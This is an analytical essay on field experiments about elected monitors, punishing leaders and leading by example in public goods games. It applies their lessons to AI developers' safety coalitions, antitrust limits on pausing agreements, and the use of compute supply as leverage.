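Most leaders in the laboratory got their position by chance and led strangers for an hour or two. Real leaders usually know the people they lead, will meet them again and were often elected by them. Researchers have therefore run similar experiments with coffee farmers in Uganda, forest users in Ethiopia and villagers in Bolivia.

### Farmers who elect a monitor

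Ugandan farmers who sell their coffee through a cooperative can get a better price than they would alone. But once a cooperative exists, local middlemen raise their prices to compete with it. They also collect the crop at the farm and pay cash, so each member is tempted to sell to them and leave the others to keep the cooperative going. If too many members do this, joint selling collapses. In a survey, over 70% of members said their cooperative forbids and punishes selling to middlemen.

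Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman had 1,543 members of 50 such cooperatives play a public goods game, and published the results in 2011. *Essays on Leadership Selection and Public Goods Provision in Self-Help Organizations* (Grossman, 2011) describes the experiment in detail. The farmers played six rounds in groups of about ten, drawn from several neighbouring villages, and could not talk to each other. Each received 10 coins a round, worth about half a day's wage. The experimenters doubled whatever the group contributed and divided it equally, so the marginal per capita return was about 0.2.

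The experiment had three types of group, with about 50 groups of each. One type had no monitor. In the other two, one player became the monitor after the second round, by lot in one type and by secret ballot in the other, and kept the role to the end. The monitor no longer contributed or shared in the pot, but still received 10 coins a round and could spend one of them to take 3 from another player. Monitors saw a list of contributions without names, so they chose which amounts to fine and could not favour friends or take revenge.

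A monitor could fine each player only once a round. A fine of 3 coins cancelled the gain from keeping just under 4 coins, so a selfish farmer would have given no more than that to avoid even a certain fine. A selfish monitor would never have fined anyone, because higher contributions earned the monitor nothing.

| | Monitor chosen by lot | Elected monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions in round 3, compared with no monitor | +16.6% | +24.4% |
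| Contributions in rounds 3–6, compared with no monitor | +15.0% | +25.4% |
| Players fined in round 3 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Players fined in round 6 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Extra contribution after a fine | 0.6 coins | almost 1 coin |

Monitors raised contributions whether they were elected or chosen by lot, but players gave about 9% more under elected monitors (p = 0.005). Contributions rose as soon as the group had a monitor, before anyone had seen a fine.

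These gains are percentages of what farmers gave without a monitor, which Grossman's estimates imply was roughly 4 coins out of 10, so they are smaller as shares of the endowment. A monitor chosen by lot added about 6% of the endowment and an elected one about 10%, whereas the power to fine added 20% under a leader in Aachen. The Ugandan fine was weaker, since an Aachen leader could take up to 60 points a round from three followers.

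The fines were also expensive. Monitors imposed seven or eight over the four rounds, and each cost the group 4 coins, for a total of about 31. The extra contributions earned the group roughly 22 coins under a monitor chosen by lot and 37 under an elected one. On these rough figures, the gains exceeded the cost of the fines only under elected monitors.

### Legitimacy or something else?

Grossman attributes the difference between the two types of monitor to legitimacy, by which he means that people accept an authority's right to govern and feel obliged to follow it. Elections might also have worked by selecting better or stricter monitors.

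There is little evidence that the elected monitors were better suited to the job. They were more often male, wealthier, better educated and born in the village, but among monitors chosen by lot these characteristics made no difference to contributions. The elected monitors had also given less in the round before they took over, an average of 3.5 coins compared with 5.0 for those chosen by lot. Voters could not have known this, because contributions were anonymous.

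Strictness is harder to rule out. Both kinds of monitor fined about the same number of players, mostly the lowest contributors. But Grossman also compared elected monitors with monitors chosen by lot who faced similar contributions. In round 3, the lowest contribution to escape a fine averaged 4.0 coins under elected monitors and 2.9 under the others. The gap then shrank and was gone by round 6. Grossman considers this weak evidence that elected monitors were stricter. Still, farmers may have expected elected monitors to be stricter at the start, which would explain the higher contributions in round 3 even if farmers felt no obligation.

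The reaction to fines is better evidence for legitimacy. Players who had just paid a fine raised their contributions more if they had elected the monitor, even after Grossman controlled for how the monitor had punished in that round. Low contributors tend to give more next time anyway, but this should apply under both kinds of monitor.

The experiment does not show whether it matters who wins. Taking part in a vote might make people more cooperative even if the experimenters ignored the result, but no group voted and had its result ignored. Grossman cites an experiment by Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman in which a policy raised cooperation more when the players had chosen it democratically. In Magdeburg, however, groups that chose the threat of exclusion gave only slightly more than groups that had it imposed on them. Choosing a person may matter more than choosing a rule, but these experiments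 differ in too many ways to tell.

Ugandan monitors also had no reason to please their voters, since they never stood for election again. *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* (2024) cites work by Castillo and Hamman (2021) suggesting that elected authorities are particularly effective when they face repeated elections.

### From the game to the coffee harvest

Grossman then compared the farmers' choices in the game with how they sold their coffee. In groups with an elected monitor, farmers who had sold through their cooperative in the past season gave significantly more than those who had sold only to middlemen. He found no such link in the other groups. He explains this by suggesting that an elected monitor resembles the managers farmers already deal with, so they behave in the game as they do outside it. This is plausible, but finding a significant link in only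 one type of group does not show that the types differ.

Members also seemed more likely to sell through their cooperative if they regarded its manager as legitimate. Those who knew how the manager had been elected were about 12 percentage points more likely to do so, and those who received receipts were about 13 points more likely. Grossman and Baldassarri (2012) use both the survey and the experiment in *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation* to argue that central authorities raise cooperation and that how they gain power also affects it.

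The survey adds less than the experiment because selling through the cooperative could explain members' answers. Members who sell through it have more reason to find out how it elects its manager, and those who never do have no sales to get receipts for. This explanation is just as plausible as legitimacy leading members to sell.

### Leaders and forests in Ethiopia

Baldassarri and Grossman created their monitors for the experiment. *Leader Punishment and Cooperation in Groups* (Kosfeld and Rustagi, 2015) studied people who already led groups that manage shared forests in Ethiopia. The leaders could punish group members in a social dilemma experiment but did not play themselves. They all faced the same situation but punished in very different ways.

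Some leaders emphasised equality and efficiency. These aims sometimes justify different penalties. If one member gives less than the rest, a penalty makes the group's earnings more equal. If nobody gives anything, earnings are already equal, and only a leader who cares about the group's total earnings has a reason to penalise members. Other leaders were antisocial and punished members whether or not they had contributed.

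Groups whose leaders emphasised equality and efficiency managed their forests well, while groups with antisocial leaders managed theirs relatively poorly. We would expect this if leaders behave the same way when managing forests as they do in the experiment.

However, this is a correlation, since Kosfeld and Rustagi did not assign leaders to groups. A group that already looks after its forest may pick a fair-minded leader, and a leader who has spent years dealing with members who take too much may become harsh. The leader's choices in the experiment would then match the state of the forest even if the leader had not affected it. Grossman points out the same difficulty with punishment in general, which both influences cooperation and responds to it. Comparing forests before and after a change of leader would help, particularly if the old leader left for reasons unrelated to the forest.

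The Ugandan experiment gives good evidence of cause and effect in a six-round game, while the Ethiopian study covers an outcome that matters to people's livelihoods but leaves the cause uncertain.

How leaders are paid may matter as much as their attitudes. The review *Punishment* describes an experiment in Liberia by Beekman and colleagues, in which punishment by leaders promoted cooperation when the leaders received a flat fee, but not when they profited from punishing. The Ugandan monitors also received a fixed amount, and had to pay out of it for each fine they imposed. Their results may therefore be weak evidence about leaders who can keep what they take, and in the laboratory power led to the worst abuses when leaders could do so.

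### Going first in Bolivia

Jack and Recalde (2015), in *Leadership and the voluntary provision of public goods*, tested leading by example with real authorities in 52 rural Bolivian communities, which averaged 27 households. Each community elects an unpaid president, who organises collective work and deals with outsiders. The public good was a set of environmental books for the local school.

Twelve households from each community were invited to a meeting, where those who came split into two sessions of four to six people. Each person earned 35 bolivianos for completing a survey and could put any part of that money in an envelope to buy books, which cost 10 bolivianos each. Including the fee for attending, a person could earn 45 bolivianos, about a day's wage.

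In some sessions everyone contributed in private. In others, either the president or a randomly chosen member announced a contribution first, and the rest then gave in private. Jack and Recalde stressed that nobody would find out what the followers had given, so the president could not reward or punish them afterwards.

These detailed estimates come from *Local leadership and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Jack and Recalde, 2013), an earlier version of the paper. The last two columns show the change from private giving.

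| | Everyone gives in private | Random member goes first | President goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total per session (bolivianos) | 42.9 | −0.6 | +9.1 |
| Share of people giving at least 10 | 38% | +9 points | +15 points |
| The leader's own contribution (bolivianos) | 7.8 | +1.6 | +6.1 |

The president raised the total by about 20%, though this is significant only at the 10% level. The random member had no detectable effect on the total, but the margin of error is about plus or minus 9 bolivianos, so a gain nearly as large as the president's is possible. The direct comparison between the president and the random member is more convincing (p = 0.034).

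Most of the president's effect on total giving seems to come from the president's own contribution. If presidents gave about 6 bolivianos more than people giving in private, only about 3 of the extra 9 came from the followers, or well under 1 boliviano each. These figures come from separate regressions, so the split is approximate. Presidents gave about the same as everyone else in private, although Jack and Recalde observed only eight presidents giving that way. Presidents apparently gave more in public because people were watching, or because they expected others to follow.

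The share of followers who gave at least 10 bolivianos rose by about 15 percentage points when they saw a president give that much. It fell by about 19 points when the president gave less, so a first mover can reduce giving in a village too. When a randomly chosen member gave at least 10, the share rose by 12 points, which is not significantly different from the president's 15.

A president's standing therefore appears to lead the president to set a better example. It may also make followers more willing to copy a given example, but the evidence for this is weaker because Jack and Recalde let leaders choose their own contributions. A president who gives a lot may differ from one who gives little in other ways that followers know about.

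The Bolivian experiment tested whether followers treat the leader's contribution as information about the books. Half of the participants, always including the leader, could look through the books beforehand. When a randomly chosen member led and gave generously, the share of followers giving at least 10 bolivianos rose by 18 percentage points among those who had not seen the books, but by only 6 among those who had. When the president led and gave generously, the share rose by 14 points among those who had not seen the books and by 19 among those who had. Followers seem to have had some other reason to copy the president, perhaps respect or a wish to return a favour. The estimates are too imprecise to be sure that presidents and random members differ in this respect.

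Some of the presidents' influence may come from their personal traits rather than their office, because communities may elect people whom others would follow anyway. Compared with other participants, presidents were more often men, had more education and wealth, and participated more in community meetings. Jack and Recalde found that random members who resembled presidents in such ways had more influence than those who did not.

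### Standing outside the game

Results from field experiments differ on how much a leader's personal characteristics matter. In Uganda, a monitor's age, wealth and education did not help predict contributions. But in *Are the elder more effective implementing punishment?*, Asiedu and Ibanez (2014) found that older people in two Ghanaian cities punished more effectively than younger ones, which they link to a cultural norm of respect for elders. Where people already agree on whom to respect, a vote may add less than it did among the Ugandan farmers, who came from several villages and had no established leader in their group.

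*Elections and collective action*, a study of traditional institutions in Liberia, points out that most field experiments introduce elections into new institutions that exist alongside the traditional ones. Replacing a chief whom people have long accepted is different, because the old way of choosing leaders may have its own legitimacy. The Ugandan study compared an election with a lottery, and few real leaders are chosen by lottery.

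Even so, these studies can show things that an experiment with students cannot. Students have no president whose example they might respect, and researchers cannot compare how they play with what they do with their coffee or forest. Students also rarely have to deal afterwards with what the other players think of them. *Endogenous Institutions* (2023) describes an experiment designed around this last difference, in which monitors can see what others contribute but cannot fine anyone. The monitors can influence people only if those people care what a monitor says about them outside the game.

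None of the field studies involved commercial rivals. Farmers in a cooperative may be tempted to let others do the work, but a neighbour who sells more coffee does not usually take their customers. A company that spends money on a public good may lose business to competitors that do not. In the Ugandan game, each coin contributed left the giver one coin behind every other contributor. Falling behind matters more if it can put you out of business.

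Rivalry also changes the motive for punishing. A monitor who spends 1 coin to take 3 from a rival gains 2 coins relative to them, whether the rival is a free rider or a generous contributor. The Ugandan monitors were not competing with the people they fined and had no share in the pot. A company that led its industry and could fine the others would be competing with them, so they would have good reason to doubt its motives even if they had elected it. Companies may also react differently from farmers to an authority they have voted for, since their managers answer to shareholders who took no part in the vote.

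## AI developers: membership of a safety coalition

AI developers contribute to a public good, a lower risk of serious accidents and misuse, when they do safety work that also protects others or hold back a model that might be dangerous. Everyone benefits, including developers that did nothing, but a developer that holds back a model bears most of the burden and may lose customers to its rivals. Because no developer can be excluded from the benefit of lower risk, a coalition that expels a member can only withhold other things, such as shared research or a say in safety standards.

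### How the game fits

At least one developer's description of itself fits a conditional cooperator. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that the company would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, contrasts this with a 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no developer paused. Felstead says this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

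Anthropic does not expect much from leading by example either, because it thinks a pause by one company would mainly change which company is in front. In the 25-point game, a leader who contributes everything loses 15 points and then starts the next round with a new endowment. A developer that pauses could fall behind permanently, so it needs more confidence that others will follow than a laboratory leader does.

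The comparison is imperfect in other ways. Some safety work pays for itself because customers want reliable models, and developers would do that part without any threat. It is also hard to tell who is free riding when one company delays a release, another publishes research, and the two differ in size and wealth. In the experiment by Levati and colleagues, unequal endowments made exclusion power ineffective, and developers are far less alike than the players were.

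### What expulsion could take away

Suppose that four companies in the 25-point game each give 20 points to safety, and that a company outside the coalition still gets the full benefit of what the others give. A company then gains 12 points a round by giving nothing, so it is better off outside unless membership is worth at least that much in other ways.

Even that is not enough if the coalition takes time to notice that a company has stopped contributing. If membership is worth 15 points, a company that gives nothing for one round gains 12, and after its expulsion it is 3 points a round worse off than if it had stayed and contributed, so it takes four rounds to lose what it gained. If membership is worth 24 points, it loses the gain in one round. A company that expects the next year or two to decide the race will not care much about a penalty that builds up slowly.

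Information about threats is probably the most useful thing that members share, but withholding it is a poor penalty. If members learn of a new way to steal AI models and don't warn an expelled rival, thieves are more likely to steal that rival's model, and everyone may suffer from what the thieves do with it. Unlike removing a free rider in Jena, withholding the warning could reduce the public good itself. Members therefore have a reason to keep sharing, and a free rider can expect them to.

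Joint research is easier to withhold, though a leading developer can do much of it alone and can read what the others publish. Expulsion might damage a company's reputation if its customers or staff care about membership. A say in standards could be the most valuable benefit, but only if the standards affect what a company can sell.

### The coalitions in December 2026

There are four main coalitions. The table lists the companies in each and the little that is public about enforcement.

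| Coalition | Companies | What members get | Who judges compliance | Expulsions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Safety and threat information, joint research funding | No known judge | No known case |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | A say in standards for tests, incident reports and auditors | Undecided | Rules undecided |
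| White House Joint Commitment | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Public credit, contact with the government's task force | Each company's own board committee, with an auditor it hires | No known procedure |
| Paris Call | Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and six others | Public credit | No known judge | No known procedure |

No single company can expel another from any of these coalitions. That may matter little, since the voting groups in Magdeburg managed without a leader. However, those voters saw exactly what everyone had contributed, and the experimenters carried out the group's decision.

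**The Frontier Model Forum** is a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists the six members in the table. The members support a fund for independent safety research and have a voluntary agreement to share information, although the Forum has published very few details about how this works. The main benefit the Forum could take away from a member is therefore information that the other members have reason to keep sharing with it.

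The Forum may become more important. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the US government's AI task force will now communicate with the signatories of the Joint Commitment through the Forum. However, two signatories, Nvidia and SpaceX, are not on Felstead's list of members. If the Forum also passes messages to non-members, a company that left would not lose this channel to the task force.

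**The Standards Authority for Frontier AI** does not exist yet. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed a self-regulator like the one for US stockbrokers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google first wanted a body with federal oversight. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The companies then decided to go ahead without the government, hoping to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, they do not seem to have announced a launch.

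The most detailed public account is Li Jia's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of a report by the news site The Information. The authority would support outside testing before a model's release, write rules for reporting incidents, certify auditors, and turn developers' existing promises into specific practices. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself or leave this to the US Commerce Department, whose testing centre some members consider too small for the job. It also had not decided who could join. Meta and many developers of open-source models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, but the standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

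Nobody has said what would happen to a member that broke the rules. Stan reports that the authority's enforcement powers are still open.

Six companies signed the **Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities** at the White House on 29 September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan based on independent audits and internal controls. It had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to those listed in Stan's (2026) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company is to set up a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

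These promises are about procedure, and each company chooses its own auditor and writes its own standards. The promises set no date by which the auditors must finish, and the deadlines do not require a company to share its auditor's findings with the other signatories. Without those findings, the signatories could not tell which company to expel, even if they had the power to do so.

In October, the government's task force told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the commitment is voluntary, and Faisal finds no clear penalty in it for missing a deadline.

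Li reports that the heads of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed the earlier plan for a regulator with government involvement, but both companies signed the Joint Commitment. Their decisions resemble the votes in Drouvelis and colleagues' experiment, where the most common choice was to give the leader no power. A coalition without penalties attracts more members, including some that would refuse to join a stricter one.

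**The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security** followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ten companies and six countries signed. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but did not agree on common limits to risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. Several signatories, such as the video company Synthesia, do not compete to build the most capable general models, so their restraint would add little to the public good.

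Only Anthropic and OpenAI take part in all four coalitions. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but not to the Joint Commitment, and no Chinese developer belongs to any of the four. Membership is therefore weak evidence of who contributes. Because the coalitions overlap, a company expelled from one could also point to its membership in another, whereas an excluded player in Jena had no other group to join.

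### Why expulsion from FINRA works

The planned Standards Authority is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that oversees more than 3,000 US brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules for its member firms, inspects the firms, and can fine, suspend or expel them. Expulsion usually ends a firm's business, because US law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to belong.

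FINRA's power comes from Congress. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves most of its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. The courts have also begun to limit what FINRA can do alone. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped it from expelling a firm called Alpine Securities until the Commission had reviewed the case. The judges thought a private body probably could not lawfully put a company out of business without prior government review.

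FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, is a closer parallel because expulsion hurt brokers even when membership was voluntary. Brokers did not have to join until 1983, but from the association's start in the late 1930s, the law allowed members to deny outsiders the discounts that dealers gave each other. A broker who stayed out had to pay the same prices as the public, which made it very hard to compete in parts of the business.

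AI developers could copy only part of this. Brokers constantly trade with one another, so they could withhold discounts from outsiders. Members of a safety coalition mostly sell to customers outside it, and an expelled developer could keep selling to those customers. Congress also let the brokers treat outsiders worse, and the Standards Authority would not have that permission.

### Could a voluntary authority have the same force?

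Outsiders could make membership necessary. Insurers might refuse to cover a model without the authority's approval, or large customers might refuse to buy it. A government could go further and require membership by law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the Joint Commitment binding. Nordhaus's climate club relies on an outside penalty of this kind.

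An authority with a few large members would still struggle to expel one. FINRA can remove a small broker and have thousands left. If the Standards Authority expelled one of its three founders, it would lose much of its influence over the industry, and the expelled company might stop its remaining safety work. The groups in Amsterdam tolerated selfish behaviour from central players for a similar reason. The threat of expulsion would be more credible against a small developer, whose restraint matters less.

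The three companies could start by borrowing a rule that worked in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. Costly standards would apply only once a certain number of leading developers had accepted them. This would protect the first developers to sign, but it would do nothing about a member that later broke the rules.

A strong authority would also bring new risks. Li reports that some people in the industry fear it could become a barrier to entry, particularly for open-source developers. The founders would help write rules for their competitors, and could set requirements that large companies meet easily but small ones cannot afford.

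### When expulsion becomes a boycott

The main US law on agreements between competitors is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, whatever the justification. Courts can apply either standard to a group boycott, in which competitors jointly refuse to deal with another firm.

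The leading case on expulsion is *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1985. About 100 office supply shops owned a cooperative that bought goods in bulk and paid its profits back to members. The members voted to expel one shop, Pacific Stationery, without giving it a reason or a hearing. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative at the listed prices but no longer received a share of the profits, and it sued.

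The Court ruled that the expulsion was not illegal per se. It could have been only if the cooperative had market power, or exclusive access to something a shop needed to compete. In earlier cases where the Court had condemned such conduct outright, dominant firms had typically cut a competitor off from a necessary supplier, facility or market, without a plausible argument that this made the market work better. The lack of a hearing did not determine whether the expulsion was illegal.

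Under this test, the more a safety coalition's penalty would deter a free rider, the more likely a court is to treat it as an illegal boycott. Expulsion from the Frontier Model Forum would probably pass because a developer can compete without the Forum's help, but that also makes expulsion a weak threat. If no large customer would buy a model without the Standards Authority's approval, expulsion would be a powerful threat, but the authority would then control something that developers need in order to compete.

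An older case shows that a safety purpose does not remove the problem. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a maker of gas heaters complained that a trade association had refused to approve its product and that gas companies in the association would not supply gas for it. The association said it tested for safety, but the heater maker alleged that the tests were arbitrary and influenced by its competitors. The Supreme Court held that these allegations, if true, described a per se violation.

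A coalition can reduce the risk by judging everyone against published standards, letting an independent body decide, and allowing appeals. A US law also guarantees rule-of-reason treatment to organisations that develop standards, but only if they are open, balance different interests and follow fair procedures. An authority run by three competitors would have to change considerably to qualify. The law protects only the organisation, not the companies that take part in it.

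These precautions don't necessarily weaken the penalty. The automatic rule that Croson and colleagues tested worked well, and an impartial rule also gives members less reason to suspect that a rival is using safety as an excuse to penalize them. Such a rule would be hard to write, however, because developers have no agreed measure of how much each contributes.

### Agreeing to pause

The contribution itself can also be illegal. Competitors who agree to stop developing or selling products are restricting output, which courts ordinarily condemn per se. Felstead applies this to a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the others stop work on similar models. They resume once they have met certain safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions:

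| Version | What the developers agree | Antitrust risk according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Nothing, since each decides alone under public pressure | Little |
| Pausing agreement | To pause when any member's model fails | Considerable |
| Shared auditor | Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells them when to pause | Easier to defend, but still a risk |
| Legal requirement | Nothing, since the law orders the pause | None |

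The voluntary pause is legally safe because Section 1 applies only to agreements. It is also a form of leading by example, and a developer that does not pause faces no penalty. The shared auditor is riskier because one company's failed test would reduce another company's output, even though the two had never signed anything with each other.

Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause effective, such as verification and consequences for breaking it, also help prove that an illegal agreement exists. In the laboratory, by contrast, players can threaten each other at no legal risk, and these threats raise contributions.

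Safety may not be an accepted defence either. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering association's rule against competing on price. The association argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards AI developers, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside the market. But a company's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages, so the company may not sign an agreement even if it would survive in court.

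### Lawsuits and the case against an exemption

Anyone who sued over a slowdown would have to show that the companies had agreed on it. Companies can legally watch each other and act alike, and several executives saying that development should slow down would be fairly weak evidence of an agreement. Private talks could look worse. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were discussing a standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination on testing and auditing. Talks about standards are not an agreement to slow down, but a plaintiff's lawyers could question the companies about them.

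The government seems unlikely to challenge the Joint Commitment itself. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, helps lead the task force behind it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The commission is one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. But its approval would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and informal encouragement from officials does not make an otherwise illegal agreement lawful.

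An exemption from antitrust law would help developers that want to coordinate, but there are good reasons not to give them a broad one. An agreement to go slowly can protect the companies' profits as well as the public. The leading companies would benefit most from a rule that froze everyone's position, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the motive was safety or profit. Felstead, who favours more cooperation on safety, opposes a general exemption for this reason and because a few companies already dominate parts of the industry.

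The coalitions may also not need an exemption for much of what they do now. Developers can probably share safety research and write common tests under the rule of reason, provided they don't share prices or release plans. They can also ask the Justice Department for its opinion on a specific plan before they start. They need legal protection most for a binding pause, or for expelling a member from a body that developers cannot do without.

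Congress and regulators have narrower options for those cases. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that Congress could permit restrictions on output that demonstrably reduce a specific risk, for a limited time and subject to review. Regulators could also replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Ferguson voted against the withdrawal. New guidelines would make the regulators' behaviour easier to predict but would not stop a private lawsuit.

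The simplest legal solution is legislation, which Congress eventually chose for stockbrokers. If a law required developers to pause at certain thresholds, or to belong to a supervised authority, companies that complied would not be conspiring with each other. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest answer and the least likely in the near term. It would also give the power to penalize to the government instead of the developer that wanted to lead.

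## AI developers: access to compute and models

A large AI developer loses little when a safety coalition expels it. But every developer needs chips and data centres, and many smaller companies build their products on someone else's model. Suppliers of compute or models could refuse to serve a careless developer.

A refusal to supply deters only if the target needs the input, cannot easily replace it, and believes the supplier can afford to lose the sale. Suppose a follower in the 25-point game also buys access to the leader's AI model. Access is worth 30 points a round to the follower, and a free model is worth 20. The follower would then lose only 10 points a round by losing access, less than the 12 points gained by withholding 20 from the public good. If the free model were worth 10, the follower would lose 20 points and would do better to contribute.

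The leader also loses money by refusing to sell. If the leader earns 5 points a round from the sale, refusing for one round is worthwhile only if the follower then contributes at least 12.5 more points, because the leader gets back 0.4 points for each point contributed.

The main inputs do quite differently on these conditions:

| Input | Who can refuse it | Does a frontier developer need it? | Substitutes | Cost of refusing |
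|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented data centres | Cloud companies, SpaceX | Yes, unless it owns its own | Other suppliers, but not quickly | High, unless another tenant is waiting |
| Chips | Nvidia and a few other designers | Yes | Few | Lost sales, and customers who turn to other chips |
| A rival's model | The rival | Rarely | Its own model, open-weight models | Low |
| Early access to a restricted model | The model's developer, sometimes the government | No, but it is useful | Few | Low, but software stays less secure |
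| Permission to sell a model | The US government | Yes | None for a US company | Falls mostly on customers and the US industry |

### Who owns the chips

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei also design AI chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power ("compute") at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. Google owned the most, thanks to the chips it designs itself.

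Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the leading AI developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in millions of Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent.

| Developer | Compute used | 90% range | Who owns most of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Its parent company, Google |
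| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Its parent company, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Itself (now part of SpaceX) |

OpenAI and Anthropic, the only developers in all four main safety coalitions, own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, some of which also compete with them. A developer in this position can't cut off a rival's compute, but a rival that supplies its hardware may be able to withdraw it.

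Google is the exception because it designs chips, owns more compute than anyone else and rents some of it to Anthropic. It could put pressure on Anthropic if it wanted to lead on safety, but it would have much less power over Meta or SpaceX, which own large data centres.

A developer that loses one supplier can look for another. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers, so in principle there is plenty to rent, but much of it is already in use and moving takes time. Chips are harder to replace than data centres because few companies design them and most of those rely on TSMC.

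The longest-running refusal to supply chips is the US government's restriction on sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, imposed in 2022 for national security reasons. This gave Chinese developers a strong reason to buy from Huawei, even though Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. A long refusal can therefore help create a substitute that makes the refusal less effective. OpenAI and Anthropic are also trying to depend less on their suppliers. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that OpenAI unveiled its own chip in June and that Anthropic is hiring a chip design team. Their own chips would protect them from a refusal, but would not give them anything to withhold from rivals unless they sold chips or rented out data centres.

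### A landlord with a safety condition

Only one supplier appears to have publicly tied a leading developer's compute to safety. In May 2026 SpaceX, whose AI division competes with Anthropic, agreed to rent Anthropic the Colossus 1 data centre, which holds about 220,000 Nvidia chips. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that it would supply compute to AI companies that were taking the right steps to make AI good for humanity. SpaceX reserved the right to take it back "if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity".

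Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, assumes that Musk himself would decide what counts as harm. Musk had called Anthropic "evil" three months before the deal. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, points out that it is unclear whether the contract contains the harm condition at all.

Musk may not need the condition anyway. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice after an initial period. The earliest they can give notice is January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. Under these terms, even if SpaceX decided today to punish Anthropic, it could not take back any compute before about April 2027, whereas exclusion in Jena took effect in the next round.

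The right to leave for any reason also makes a safety penalty hard to recognise. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* quotes Musk as writing that SpaceX might need the compute "if compute gets super tight". If SpaceX gave notice, other developers could not tell whether Anthropic had done something dangerous or SpaceX wanted its chips back for commercial reasons.

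Refusing to supply Anthropic with compute could be expensive for SpaceX. Anthropic's rent is due to reach about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026, or $37 billion a year, and nearly a third of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue came from Anthropic. SpaceX would lose much less if it could find another tenant or use the chips to train its own models. 金融界's *据悉Anthropic与SpaceX算力合同不延长 月租将上调至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays word from a meeting with analysts that Anthropic does not plan to extend the contract past mid-2027, and that Musk replied he would gladly take all the compute back. If both sides are ready to end the contract, a threat to end it would have little effect.

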